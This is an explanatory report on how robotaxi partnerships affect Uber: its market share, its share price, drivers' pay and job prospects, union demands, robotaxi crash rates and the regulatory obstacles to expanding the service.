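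In August, Uber reported that its share in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, both citywide and in the areas where robotaxis operate. YipitData's figures are consistent with this because they give each company's share in a single month, not how it changed. Waymo and Uber can also both gain share if Lyft and other companies lose it.

For example, the market in an invented city could change like this over a year:

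| Company | Rides in the first year | Share | Rides in the second year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 600,000 | 60% | 744,000 | 62% |
| Waymo | 100,000 | 10% | 192,000 | 16% |
| Others | 300,000 | 30% | 264,000 | 22% |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **100%** | **1,200,000** | **100%** |

Waymo's rides nearly double in this example, and Uber still gains share. The second-year shares are YipitData's figures for San Francisco, but the first-year shares and all the ride numbers are made up, so the table shows only that both claims can be true at once.

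Uber's claim is good evidence that Waymo had not yet begun to push it out of those cities. The gain in the areas where robotaxis operate is especially relevant, because Uber's growth in the suburbs cannot explain it. But Uber did not publish its market shares or define the market. Its price cuts in San Francisco and Los Angeles may also have won some of the customers it gained, and it can't keep cutting prices every year.

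Uber and Waymo also cannot both keep gaining share indefinitely. The other companies had about 22 per cent of the San Francisco market in February. If Waymo took another 16 points entirely from them, they would have only 6 per cent left, and most of Waymo's further gains would then have to come from Uber.

That point looks some way off nationally. JPMorgan forecasts that Waymo will have more than 7 per cent of the American ride-hailing market by 2030. If Waymo had 7 per cent and the whole market had grown by at least a tenth by then, Uber and the other companies would together provide more rides than they do now. Robotaxis would hurt Uber more in the big cities where they are concentrated, but most of its American business is elsewhere.

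### What has this done to Uber's share price?

Walter Piecyk of LightShed Partners told the Financial Times in April that "milestones from Waymo [and] Tesla" had hurt Uber's shares. The newspaper reported that higher fuel costs and worries about consumer demand had also contributed. The news about Austin and Atlanta is a better test of how robotaxis affect the share price, because it was specifically about Uber's role in selling robotaxi rides.

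Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.9 per cent, to $65.56, on 24 July after the Financial Times reported that Waymo was looking at ways to leave. They had lost almost 20 per cent since the start of the year, according to TTNews. Uber has about 2.1 billion shares, judging from its second-quarter profit and earnings per share, so the company's value was down roughly $7 billion at the day's lowest point.

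The business at risk was tiny by comparison. If 500 Waymos each made 27 trips a day at $15 a trip, passengers would spend about $74 million a year, and Uber would earn about $12 million from a fee of $2.50 per trip. Losing that money evidently didn't worry investors, who seem to have taken the news as a sign that a successful developer would eventually stop needing Uber, and that others might follow.

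Uber's shares dropped another 5.3 per cent on 5 August, the day it announced its $10 billion total, but SiliconANGLE's *Uber shares slide on mixed second quarter results, weak guidance* (2026) attributed the drop to revenue and forecasts that fell short of analysts' expectations. The shares rose about 4.4 per cent, to $71.26, during trading on 4 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026). Mawakana's "crapshoot" remark was in the news that day, but Uber had also reported strong third-quarter growth.

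After those results, Szumski kept Morningstar's fair value estimate at $76 a share and considered the shares fairly priced, but rated the uncertainty "very high", partly because of Waymo's plans. It is hard to tell from Uber's current profits whether developers will still want access to its customers in 2028, when Waymo will be free to sell its own rides in Austin and Atlanta and Uber will be free to offer another company's robotaxis there.

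## What will happen to Uber's drivers?

In the second quarter of 2026, 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned more than $25 billion through Uber. Most of them work in places that robotaxis will not reach for years. But in a few American cities, drivers already compete with hundreds of robotaxis. In several of those cities, drivers' hourly pay fell in 2025, while it rose nationwide.

The $25 billion comes to about $2,450 per person for the quarter, or less than $190 a week, before fuel and other costs. Many of them must therefore work part-time or in countries where trips are cheap. A student who drives on Saturday nights can probably put up with a few lost trips, but someone who drives 50 hours a week to pay off a car may not be able to.

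### How many trips could robotaxis take?

Uber handled 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026, or 16.4 billion a year at the same pace. A robotaxi that made 25 trips a day, near the low end of the range Khosrowshahi gave in August, would make 9,125 a year if it ran every day. A full-time driver who made 12 trips a day, five days a week, would make about 3,100 a year, so each robotaxi could do the work of roughly three such drivers.

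| Robotaxis | Trips per year | Share of Uber's current trips | Equivalent in full-time drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Uber's target for 2027) | 18 million | 0.1% | About 6,000 |
| 120,000 (all the vehicles partners have committed) | 1.1 billion | 6.7% | About 350,000 |

The last column understates how many people could lose some work. The average Uber driver or courier makes only four or five trips a day, so the 1.1 billion trips equal the current work of nearly 700,000 of them.

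Robotaxis carry passengers, so their share of rides would be higher than their share of all trips. Customers spend about as much on rides as on deliveries, and Uber reports that the average delivery costs "multiples" of the average ride. If the average delivery costs twice as much, two-thirds of Uber's trips are rides, and 120,000 robotaxis would provide about 10 per cent of those rides.

Uber is also growing, with 16 per cent more trips in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. At that pace it adds about 2.3 billion trips a year, twice as many as all 120,000 robotaxis would provide. Growth will surely slow, but the robotaxis will also take many years to arrive. Worldwide, Uber's drivers and couriers could easily have more work in 2030 than now.

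That does little for drivers in cities with robotaxis, because a driver in Phoenix cannot take trips in Madrid. If the cities with robotaxis accounted for a fifth of Uber's trips, the 120,000 vehicles would carry a third of the trips in those cities. Some cities are already about halfway to that share. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites YipitData estimates that robotaxis accounted for 15 per cent of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16 per cent in Phoenix.

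The effect varies within a city too. Drivers who make short trips downtown compete directly with robotaxis, while those in distant suburbs may never have to. Drivers who work in the middle of the day could also lose more than those who work in the evening, when Uber needs human drivers to meet peak demand.

### What has happened to drivers' pay?

Much of the evidence comes from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their trips and earnings. Gridwise has compared drivers in five cities that have robotaxis with drivers across the country, and the table combines three of its comparisons. The pay figures for July come from *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, on The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers. Those for the fourth quarter come from the same site's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. The last column, from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are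 active in more cities than ever*, gives the change in the share of a fare that Uber and Lyft keep.

| City | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Platforms' share of the fare, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
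| Austin | −5.3% | – | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | – | – | −28.7% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

Hourly pay fell in every robotaxi city with available data, though by less at the end of 2025 than in the summer. The fall at the end of the year was largest in Los Angeles, where drivers ended up 5.5 percentage points behind the national trend. That would cost a driver who grosses $1,000 a week about $55 a week.

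Drivers' trips per hour also fell, by an average of 5.3 per cent in the five robotaxi cities, nearly 10 per cent in Los Angeles and 2.6 per cent nationwide, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026). So about half of the average fall in the robotaxi cities matched a nationwide decline.

The Rideshare Guy reported that drivers in Austin and Phoenix spent slightly more of their time with a passenger in the car. Drivers can be busier and still make fewer trips if each trip takes longer. The average trip might take longer if robotaxis took many of the short rides, but heavier traffic would have the same effect.

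The 2026 figures look better for drivers in San Francisco, who earned 16 per cent more per quarter than two years earlier. Passengers paid the same median price, $16.95, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. If drivers got the whole difference, a driver would earn about $88 more in a week of 60 trips.

San Francisco's drivers may not have done better than drivers elsewhere. A rise of 16 per cent over two years is a little under 8 per cent a year, and Gridwise found that drivers' pay per trip rose 7.6 per cent nationwide in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Pay per quarter also depends on hours worked. A driver who went from 300 hours a quarter at $30 an hour to 360 hours at $29 would earn 16 per cent more per quarter but less per hour.

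Drivers in Los Angeles seem to be doing worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites another Gridwise analysis, which found that they had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

Competition may explain the lower fees. Uber cannot easily raise prices where passengers can use Waymo instead, and if it lost drivers, its customers would wait longer. Taking less of each fare helps it keep both passengers and drivers. In the five cities, bonuses and other incentives also rose from 91 cents to $1.61 per trip. Cheaper insurance in California may have contributed, but it cannot be the main explanation, because the platforms' share hardly fell in Los Angeles.

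If competition is the cause, Uber and Lyft have been giving up income to protect some drivers. They could stop if they needed fewer drivers.

### How much of this is due to robotaxis?

Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the same markets. Its sample may also be unrepresentative, since drivers who install an app to track their earnings probably drive more than most.

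A larger number of drivers is one likely cause of lower pay. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reported in June 2026 that more people were signing up to drive for Uber as unemployment and the cost of living rose. If 11 drivers share the trips that 10 used to make, each makes 9 per cent fewer, with or without robotaxis.

Drivers would lose from Uber's 2026 price cuts in Los Angeles and San Francisco if the company passed the cuts on to them, but could gain if lower prices brought in enough extra trips. These price cuts came after the falls in hourly pay shown in the table, so they cannot explain them.

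The effect of fuel prices is easier to separate because Gridwise's hourly figures are for gross pay, before drivers' expenses. Higher petrol prices do not directly lower those figures, but they are an added expense for drivers that the table does not show. When California's drivers began a push to unionise, they complained of low pay, rising petrol prices and pay calculations they could not follow, according to Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*. The last two problems would exist even without robotaxis.

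Pay has also fallen in places without robotaxis. After inflation, it fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas in 2025, according to data from Solo, another app for gig workers, reported by The Rideshare Guy. Denver had the largest drop, nearly 8 per cent, though Waymo only began opening its service there in September 2026. Atlanta, which had robotaxis for the second half of 2025, was one of the three areas where pay rose, by about 1 per cent to $16.43 an hour.

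Robotaxis probably lowered hourly pay by a few per cent in the cities where they compete with Uber, especially Los Angeles. Hourly pay there fell while the national average rose, and drivers made fewer trips per hour, as you would expect if Waymo were taking passengers. But Denver shows that a city's pay can fall further for other reasons. A better study would follow the same drivers over time and compare those who work mostly inside a robotaxi's service area with those who work mostly outside it.

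### The argument over Atlanta

In Atlanta and Austin, unlike the other three cities, Uber decides whether a customer gets a Waymo or a driver. Khosrowshahi said on a podcast that Uber drivers in those two cities were "making more money", according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union disagrees. Its members have reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's cars arrived in June 2025. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union at a city council meeting in August, acknowledged that it had no combined figures, only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a WhatsApp group. She added that petrol, insurance and repair costs could be partly to blame.

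Neither account is strong evidence, because drivers are more likely to post a screenshot after a bad month than after a good one. Uber has records of every trip and could settle the matter by publishing drivers' hourly earnings in both cities before and after Waymo arrived, but it does not appear to have done so.

Both sides could also be right, because robotaxis may affect current drivers and would-be drivers differently. Khosrowshahi said that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of those already there. The Rideshare Guy reported that, according to an Uber spokesperson, the company was spending less on advertising for drivers in some cities because more were joining on their own. If Uber lets its workforce shrink as people leave, the remaining drivers may do well even as the total amount of work falls. The people who lose out would be those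 who would otherwise have started driving, and studies of drivers' pay do not include them.

Research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding robotaxis to a ride-hailing fleet need not harm drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. Uber could, for example, send a robotaxi only when no driver was nearby. Drivers would then lose few trips, and customers who found the app more reliable might use it more.

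But Uber also has to keep the robotaxis busy. If it promised a car's owner a fixed $200 a day, another trip in that car would add nothing to what it owed, while a human driver would get $9.50 for the $15 ride in the earlier examples. Uber would then have a clear reason to send the robotaxi first. The more robotaxis it owns or guarantees payments for, the stronger that reason becomes.

### How long will Uber need drivers?

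In February 2026, Khosrowshahi predicted that robots "of some kind" would carry out most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years (between 2041 and 2046), but probably not in 10, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). An Uber spokesperson said the company expected the number of drivers and couriers to keep growing for several years.

He expects the change to be slow because regulators have to approve the service, factories have to build the cars, and the sensors and software have to be good enough. Uber's own schedule supports this view, since most of the 120,000 vehicles are unlikely to arrive before 2031.

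Other forecasts are similar. S&P Global expects robotaxis to match human-driven ride-hailing in about 2040, The Rideshare Guy reported. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with about 8 per cent of the ride-hailing market. The fleet estimate may be too low. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in November 2026, and if it gets close to its reported goal of 20,000 by the end of 2027, it could pass 35,000 on its own well before 2030.

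Khosrowshahi also thinks that ride-hailing will eventually use 20 million robotaxis. At 25 trips a day each, they would make about 180 billion trips a year, 11 times Uber's current total. For that to happen, people would have to use robotaxis for many of the trips they now make in their own cars, so he is imagining a much larger market with fewer drivers.

*Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) uses US tax records to study an earlier upheaval in the same trade, the arrival of ride-hailing apps. It finds that people then entered the taxi and limousine industry much faster than before. A chart in NBER's summary of the research, *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, rises from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019.

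That history is a poor guide to whether robotaxis will create driving jobs, because the apps made it easier to become a driver and robotaxis don't need one. But it does suggest that the workforce could shrink quickly, since it grew sixfold in six years with little training and almost no hiring process.

Some trips will probably need people for longer than others. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student who worked on a George Washington University study of the subject. She said people marvel at the car and forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before". A driver can fold a wheelchair into the boot or help an elderly passenger to the door. The researchers concluded that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon.

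### What do drivers and unions want?

At the August meeting, Ramsey asked the Atlanta council to add an "impact fee" of 50 cents to $1 to each robotaxi ride. The money would fund job training, grants and other help for displaced drivers. She argued that companies that profit from automating drivers' jobs should help pay for those drivers to find new ones, Axios reported. The union also wants limits on the number of robotaxis, more public data, and a ban on robotaxis picking up passengers at the airport, where drivers can reliably find work. Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, so the city could not do all of this by itself.

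The fee would not raise much at first. Waymo had a little over 200 cars in Atlanta in September. If each made 25 trips a day, they would make about 1.8 million trips a year, and the fee would raise $0.9 million to $1.8 million. That is $900 to $1,800 each for 1,000 drivers, enough for a short course but not for a year out of work. The fund would grow with the fleet, which is sensible because the number of drivers needing help should grow too.

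On 2 March 2026, drivers from the California Gig Workers Union rallied in San Francisco with Teamsters, firefighters and city staff to demand that the city take Waymo's cars off the streets until it could guarantee safety, transparency and job protections, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. Some labour groups also support bills that would require a human operator in every vehicle. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that drivers have held similar protests in New York and other cities.

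Quartz argues, as Uber did at the Washington hearing, that drivers spend their earnings locally while much of a Waymo fare leaves town. This gives city councils a reason to care about drivers' earnings even if passengers prefer robotaxis, although passengers who pay less for a ride can also spend the savings locally.

Uber supports a planned transition for displaced workers and a system that combines drivers with robotaxis. The combined system would also give Uber an advantage over Waymo. Waymo argues that robotaxis will bring new jobs as the technology spreads, and it has offered to create a $20 million support fund for displaced drivers. At Atlanta's present fleet size, the union's fee would take at least 11 years to raise that much.

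### Would more demand help?

If robotaxis lead people to take more rides, drivers might lose fewer rides than the robotaxis gain. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tested this with electronic receipts from established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared 268 people who had started using Waymo's app with 9,493 who never had. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the Waymo users' total rides rose by 11 per cent, while their Uber trips fell at almost the same rate as the other group's.

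The result suggests that these customers used Waymo mostly for extra rides. That would be good news for drivers, but the sample is small, and YipitData describes the Waymo users as early adopters who ride unusually often. They may also have been about to travel more anyway, and without Waymo they might have taken those extra rides with Uber.

A growing market can leave less work for drivers. Suppose people in a city take 100,000 rides a day, all with human drivers. Robotaxis then arrive, demand grows by 11 per cent, and robotaxis take 15 per cent of the larger market. Drivers now have about 94,400 rides a day, nearly 6 per cent fewer than before. Demand would have to grow by about 18 per cent to keep drivers at 100,000 rides, or by 43 per cent if robotaxis took 30 per cent of the market.

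### Could drivers move to other work?

Some former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's robotaxis, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*. The work can be unpleasant. A depot worker who spoke to Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, had found human faeces and worse in the back seat. Drivers also clean up after passengers, but in their own cars, and they can choose when to work. Depots need people on fixed shifts, often at night, but a depot job may pay a regular wage, and the worker does not have to supply a car.

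In *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, Salvador (2026) reports on research suggesting that robotaxis move work into other roles instead of eliminating it. Some of the work does move, but the new roles involve much less work than driving. Suppose each robotaxi needs an hour a day of cleaning, charging and repairs, and one remote worker can look after 20 cars that run 20 hours a day. A hundred robotaxis would then provide about 35 full-time jobs and make as many trips as about 290 full-time drivers, which is roughly one new job for every eight drivers' worth of work. Half of these jobs would be remote, so they could be in another city or country.

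Better technology would reduce the number of workers further. If one person could look after 40 cars, the hundred robotaxis would need about 26 workers. Most of the improvements that make robotaxis profitable also remove these jobs.

Technicians earn more than cleaners, but they need training. In *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (February 2026), Waymo announced that it would pay for 28 scholarships for students and working technicians, and promised training resources for tens of thousands of people. The scholarships are not specifically for drivers, and 28 places would cover fewer than a tenth of the drivers in the example above.

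Uber points to other work on its own app. Khosrowshahi said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that he did not think AI would replace delivery and shopping work any time soon, Angelo reported. Delivery is probably the best alternative for most drivers, because they can start almost at once with the car they have. Uber's delivery bookings grew by 25 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But if many drivers in the same city switched, they would compete with existing couriers and with one another. Uber also works with companies that make delivery robots.

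Since October 2025, Uber has also offered paid data tasks through a business called AI Solutions. Drivers can use their phones to rate an AI system's answers, translate text or review content when they are not driving. These tasks could fill time between trips, but they are unlikely to replace a full-time income. Translators in countries with much lower wages can do the same work, which will tend to keep pay low. Khosrowshahi expects AI to be able to do the work of 70 to 80 per cent of people within 10 years, and that seems likely to include rating and translating text. He acknowledged that retraining would become a larger problem for society in five years or more.

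### What does Uber owe a driver who loses work?

In most of the United States, Uber owes very little to drivers who lose work to robotaxis, because they are independent contractors. Large employers generally have to give employees 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Many also offer severance pay, though federal law does not require it, and employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment insurance. Contractors generally get none of these, and Uber has no legal duty to retrain them.

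A driver may lose her job to robotaxis gradually, because Uber can leave her account open and offer her fewer trips. She may take months to notice that the change is permanent, and she still has to make her car payments in the meantime.

Rules protecting drivers vary by state and city. In *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, Peterson (2026) argues that New York requires app companies to provide decent pay and benefits, while in California the companies won a law that lets them avoid doing so. That law, Proposition 22, guarantees minimum earnings, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Robotaxis are more likely to affect the time drivers spend waiting between trips. If a driver's trips take 20 minutes and her average wait rises from 10 minutes to 15, she makes 14 per cent fewer trips per hour, and the guarantee does not cover the extra waiting.

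New York City has also passed a "just cause" law that stops Uber and Lyft from suspending or removing drivers without a good reason, The Rideshare Guy reported. But the law does not protect drivers from losing passengers to robotaxis. A transition fund like the one Atlanta's drivers have proposed would be more useful, since it could pay drivers who lose work without being dismissed.

Uber's layoffs in September 2026 did not involve drivers. The company planned to cut 3,300 jobs, nearly 10 per cent of its workforce, according to *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow* (Gunn, 2026). That percentage matches the roughly 34,000 employees Uber's annual report counted at the end of 2025, a figure that excludes drivers. The cuts would equal about 0.03 per cent of Uber's drivers and couriers. Gunn links them to competition from robotaxis, which may be part of the explanation,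 but in August Uber had given investors other reasons for hiring fewer people than planned, including better organisation and productivity gains from AI.

### Too few drivers in other countries

Drivers in Atlanta worry about having too little work, but Uber has been short of drivers in several other countries. In November 2026 Khosrowshahi told analysts that the company was shifting money from passenger incentives to driver incentives, according to trend.at's *Fahrermangel und hohe Benzinpreise stimmen Uber vorsichtig* (2026).

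In Brazil, Uber's busiest market by number of trips, the company ran short of motorbike drivers in the second quarter. It blamed a tight labour market and competition from delivery apps, which need the same drivers. Brazilian drivers with other offers can ask Uber for higher pay, and robotaxis are unlikely to weaken their bargaining position soon.

The shortages support Khosrowshahi's claim that Uber will need more drivers for several years. They do not help drivers in Los Angeles, where more people are available to drive and Waymo has over 900 cars. Uber has good reason to pay drivers more in Brazil, but in Los Angeles it may be cheaper to let them leave.

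## How do safety failures and regulation limit the rollout?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, according to the best published evidence. Most of Uber's other partners have not published enough data to calculate their crash rates. Uber needs those partners to supply most of its 120,000 vehicles, and each has to convince regulators that its own cars are safe.

### How often do robotaxis crash?

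The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, Smart Cities Dive reported, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

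The two counts were hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even light scrapes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the reports on 977 robotaxi incidents and excluded about a quarter, such as those in car parks. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of the rest. Those judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it in discussion.

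Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and includes Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes that injured anyone and raises the figures for human drivers to account for unreported injuries.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
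| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| Atlanta | – | −87% |
| **All cities studied** | **−68%** | **−82%** |

Austin's 4 per cent increase means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city. In San Francisco, the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use most. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two figures.

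The IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own result. Both figures depend on Waymo's count of its miles, but insurance claims show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries.

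The IIHS left out motorways because Waymo did not use them without a driver at the time. This omission matters because TechSpot reported in 2026 that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into motorway construction zones.

### Why the results apply only to Waymo

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reported enough mileage for the comparison. Nuro, Wayve and Motional use different software and sensors from Waymo, and often drive on different streets.

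Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data. That would be one crash per million miles, slightly better than Waymo, if its vehicles had driven 10 million miles, but more than twice the rate of human drivers if they had driven one million. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody outside the company can tell which mileage is closer to the truth.

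*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The pattern was similar when Waymo was excluded, but that sample was very small, and most of the crashes in it involved Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. The study therefore provides little evidence about Uber's current partners, and it can't be used to estimate how often any company's cars crash.

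A year of driving could provide enough data for a rough answer to that question for Nuro, if the company publishes its mileage. If 100 of its Lucid robotaxis drove the 3.65 million miles in the earlier example, they would have about 15 police-reportable crashes at the human rate and five at Waymo's.

At least one of Uber's partners has had trouble with regulators. Pony.ai, which is working on Uber's service in Zagreb, recalled three test cars after a crash in California, according to the California State Assembly. The state later let it test again with a safety driver, then suspended its permit a second time over safety violations during testing. Pony.ai got the permit back but has since left California.

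### School buses and school zones

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. When an analyst asked about regulation in August, Khosrowshahi named three such problems: driving near schools and school buses, dealing with emergency vehicles, and coping with power cuts that disable traffic lights.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped buses. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update, and Waymo said it had already finished this one in November. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the update was adequate.

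NHTSA's new investigation of Waymo matters to Uber because schools recorded 19 school-bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has had no such citations since March. NHTSA has not yet decided whether Waymo's update failed, and it could ask for another one or close the case.

A harsher outcome would be a ban on driving when children travel to and from school. If that took Waymo's 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta off the road for four hours a day, they would lose about 3,000 trips a day, assuming each car makes one and a half trips an hour. Uber's human drivers could cover most of those trips, but Waymo would earn less from each car.

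School zones pose a separate problem because children may run into the road. Teoh and colleagues report that the NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Emergency vehicles

In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, run a paid service in San Francisco 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, according to the California State Assembly. The state's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

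In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Uber still agreed in 2024 to put Cruise's cars on its app, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before the service started. Uber could lose another partner the same way, even if its other partners' cars drive well.

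NHTSA is still trying to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). Digital alerts are one possible remedy. Axios' *Future of Mobility* describes a system from Haas Alert, a Chicago company, that sends them when emergency vehicles are approaching. More than 5,000 American agencies have installed it. Robotaxi companies could use the alerts to reroute cars, but a car already stopped in front of a fire engine would still need a way to move clear.

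### Power cuts

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Reuters' *Blackout exposes robotaxi emergency gaps* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency director complained that police and other responders had to move the cars and were becoming "a default roadside assistance" service, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo updated its software.

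Human drivers usually treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign and take turns. Although they make mistakes, they don't all stop at once, as a fleet of robotaxis that shares the same software can. The people who help the cars remotely may then be unable to keep up. If 300 cars needed help at the same time, 15 remote workers who spent three minutes on each car would take an hour to help them all.

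It happened again on a smaller scale during the Fourth of July fireworks, when Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the waterfront. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then proposed requiring operators to prove they can clear stalled cars quickly, share live data with the city and cope with unusually heavy traffic, EVwire reported. Nuro would have to meet the same standards if it brought Uber's Lucid robotaxis into San Francisco. This could mean hiring more recovery crews and more remote staff, who were already one of the largest costs in the earlier estimates.

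### Federal rules

The federal government traditionally sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and cities regulate how people use the roads. Robotaxis blur this division because the vehicle is also the driver.

The United States has no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first, but it was still a draft in May, and versions from 2017 and 2021 had failed, according to Fortune. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reported that Congress might add robotaxi rules to a highway funding bill.

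Existing vehicle standards are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Among Uber's American partners, this mainly affects Zoox, whose vehicle has neither. NHTSA can exempt such vehicles, but the law has long limited exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, which is plenty for Zoox's present fleet but far too few for a national service. The Trump administration is rewriting the standards, which would remove the need for many exemptions. Uber's largest order does not depend on this change because it is for the Lucid Gravity, which keeps its steering wheel and pedals.

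### States and cities

Robotaxis are legal in about half of the country. Most of Uber's American launch cities are in states that already allow them, including Texas, Georgia and Nevada, so the lack of new laws elsewhere has done little to slow the first launches. That lack would matter much more for a fleet of 120,000. Harry Hartfield, who runs Uber's autonomous vehicle policy, told Axios that Chicago, Boston and New York were "incredibly important markets". By July, autonomous vehicle bills had failed in seven states, including Illinois, Virginia and Washington.

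In Washington, DC, a bill before the city council in July would limit the number of robotaxis and charge their operators 15 cents a mile. The money would go to public transport and retraining for workers, according to the newsletter rideai. A robotaxi that drove 216 miles a day, as in the earlier cost estimates, would owe about $32 a day, or $1.20 for each of its 27 trips. That would turn the 80-cent surplus per trip in the high-cost estimate into a 40-cent loss. The charge would also give operators a reason to reduce empty driving, which is its purpose.

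The bill would also require 180 days and 250,000 miles of local testing, a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Uber阻击Waymo垄断 DC自动驾驶新规掀行业大战* (2026). For a fleet of 100 cars, the fees come to $60,000 per car, almost the price of another car. Waymo has already driven more than 300,000 miles in Washington, so these rules would give it a lead of at least six months over Uber's partners. None of those partners has announced a launch there.

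Legislation to allow robotaxis has stalled in New York. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). Most of that money, however, seems to have come from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance.

### Bills that require human drivers

Some bills would require a human operator in every robotaxi, and members of Boston's city council proposed such a rule in 2025. By the earlier estimate, an operator costs more per trip than the whole fare, so a permanent requirement would make robotaxis unprofitable. Uber would have no reason to send Rivian's or Lucid's cars to a city with that rule.

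Uber's proposal for New Jersey would allow robotaxis to operate with no one in the driver's seat, but would require people to drive 85 per cent of a platform's trips. A company with 100 robotaxis each making 27 trips a day would therefore also need human drivers to make 15,300 trips a day.

A New Jersey bill would also require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, Axios reported. The Lucid would qualify, but Tesla's robotaxis could not operate there because they rely on cameras alone.

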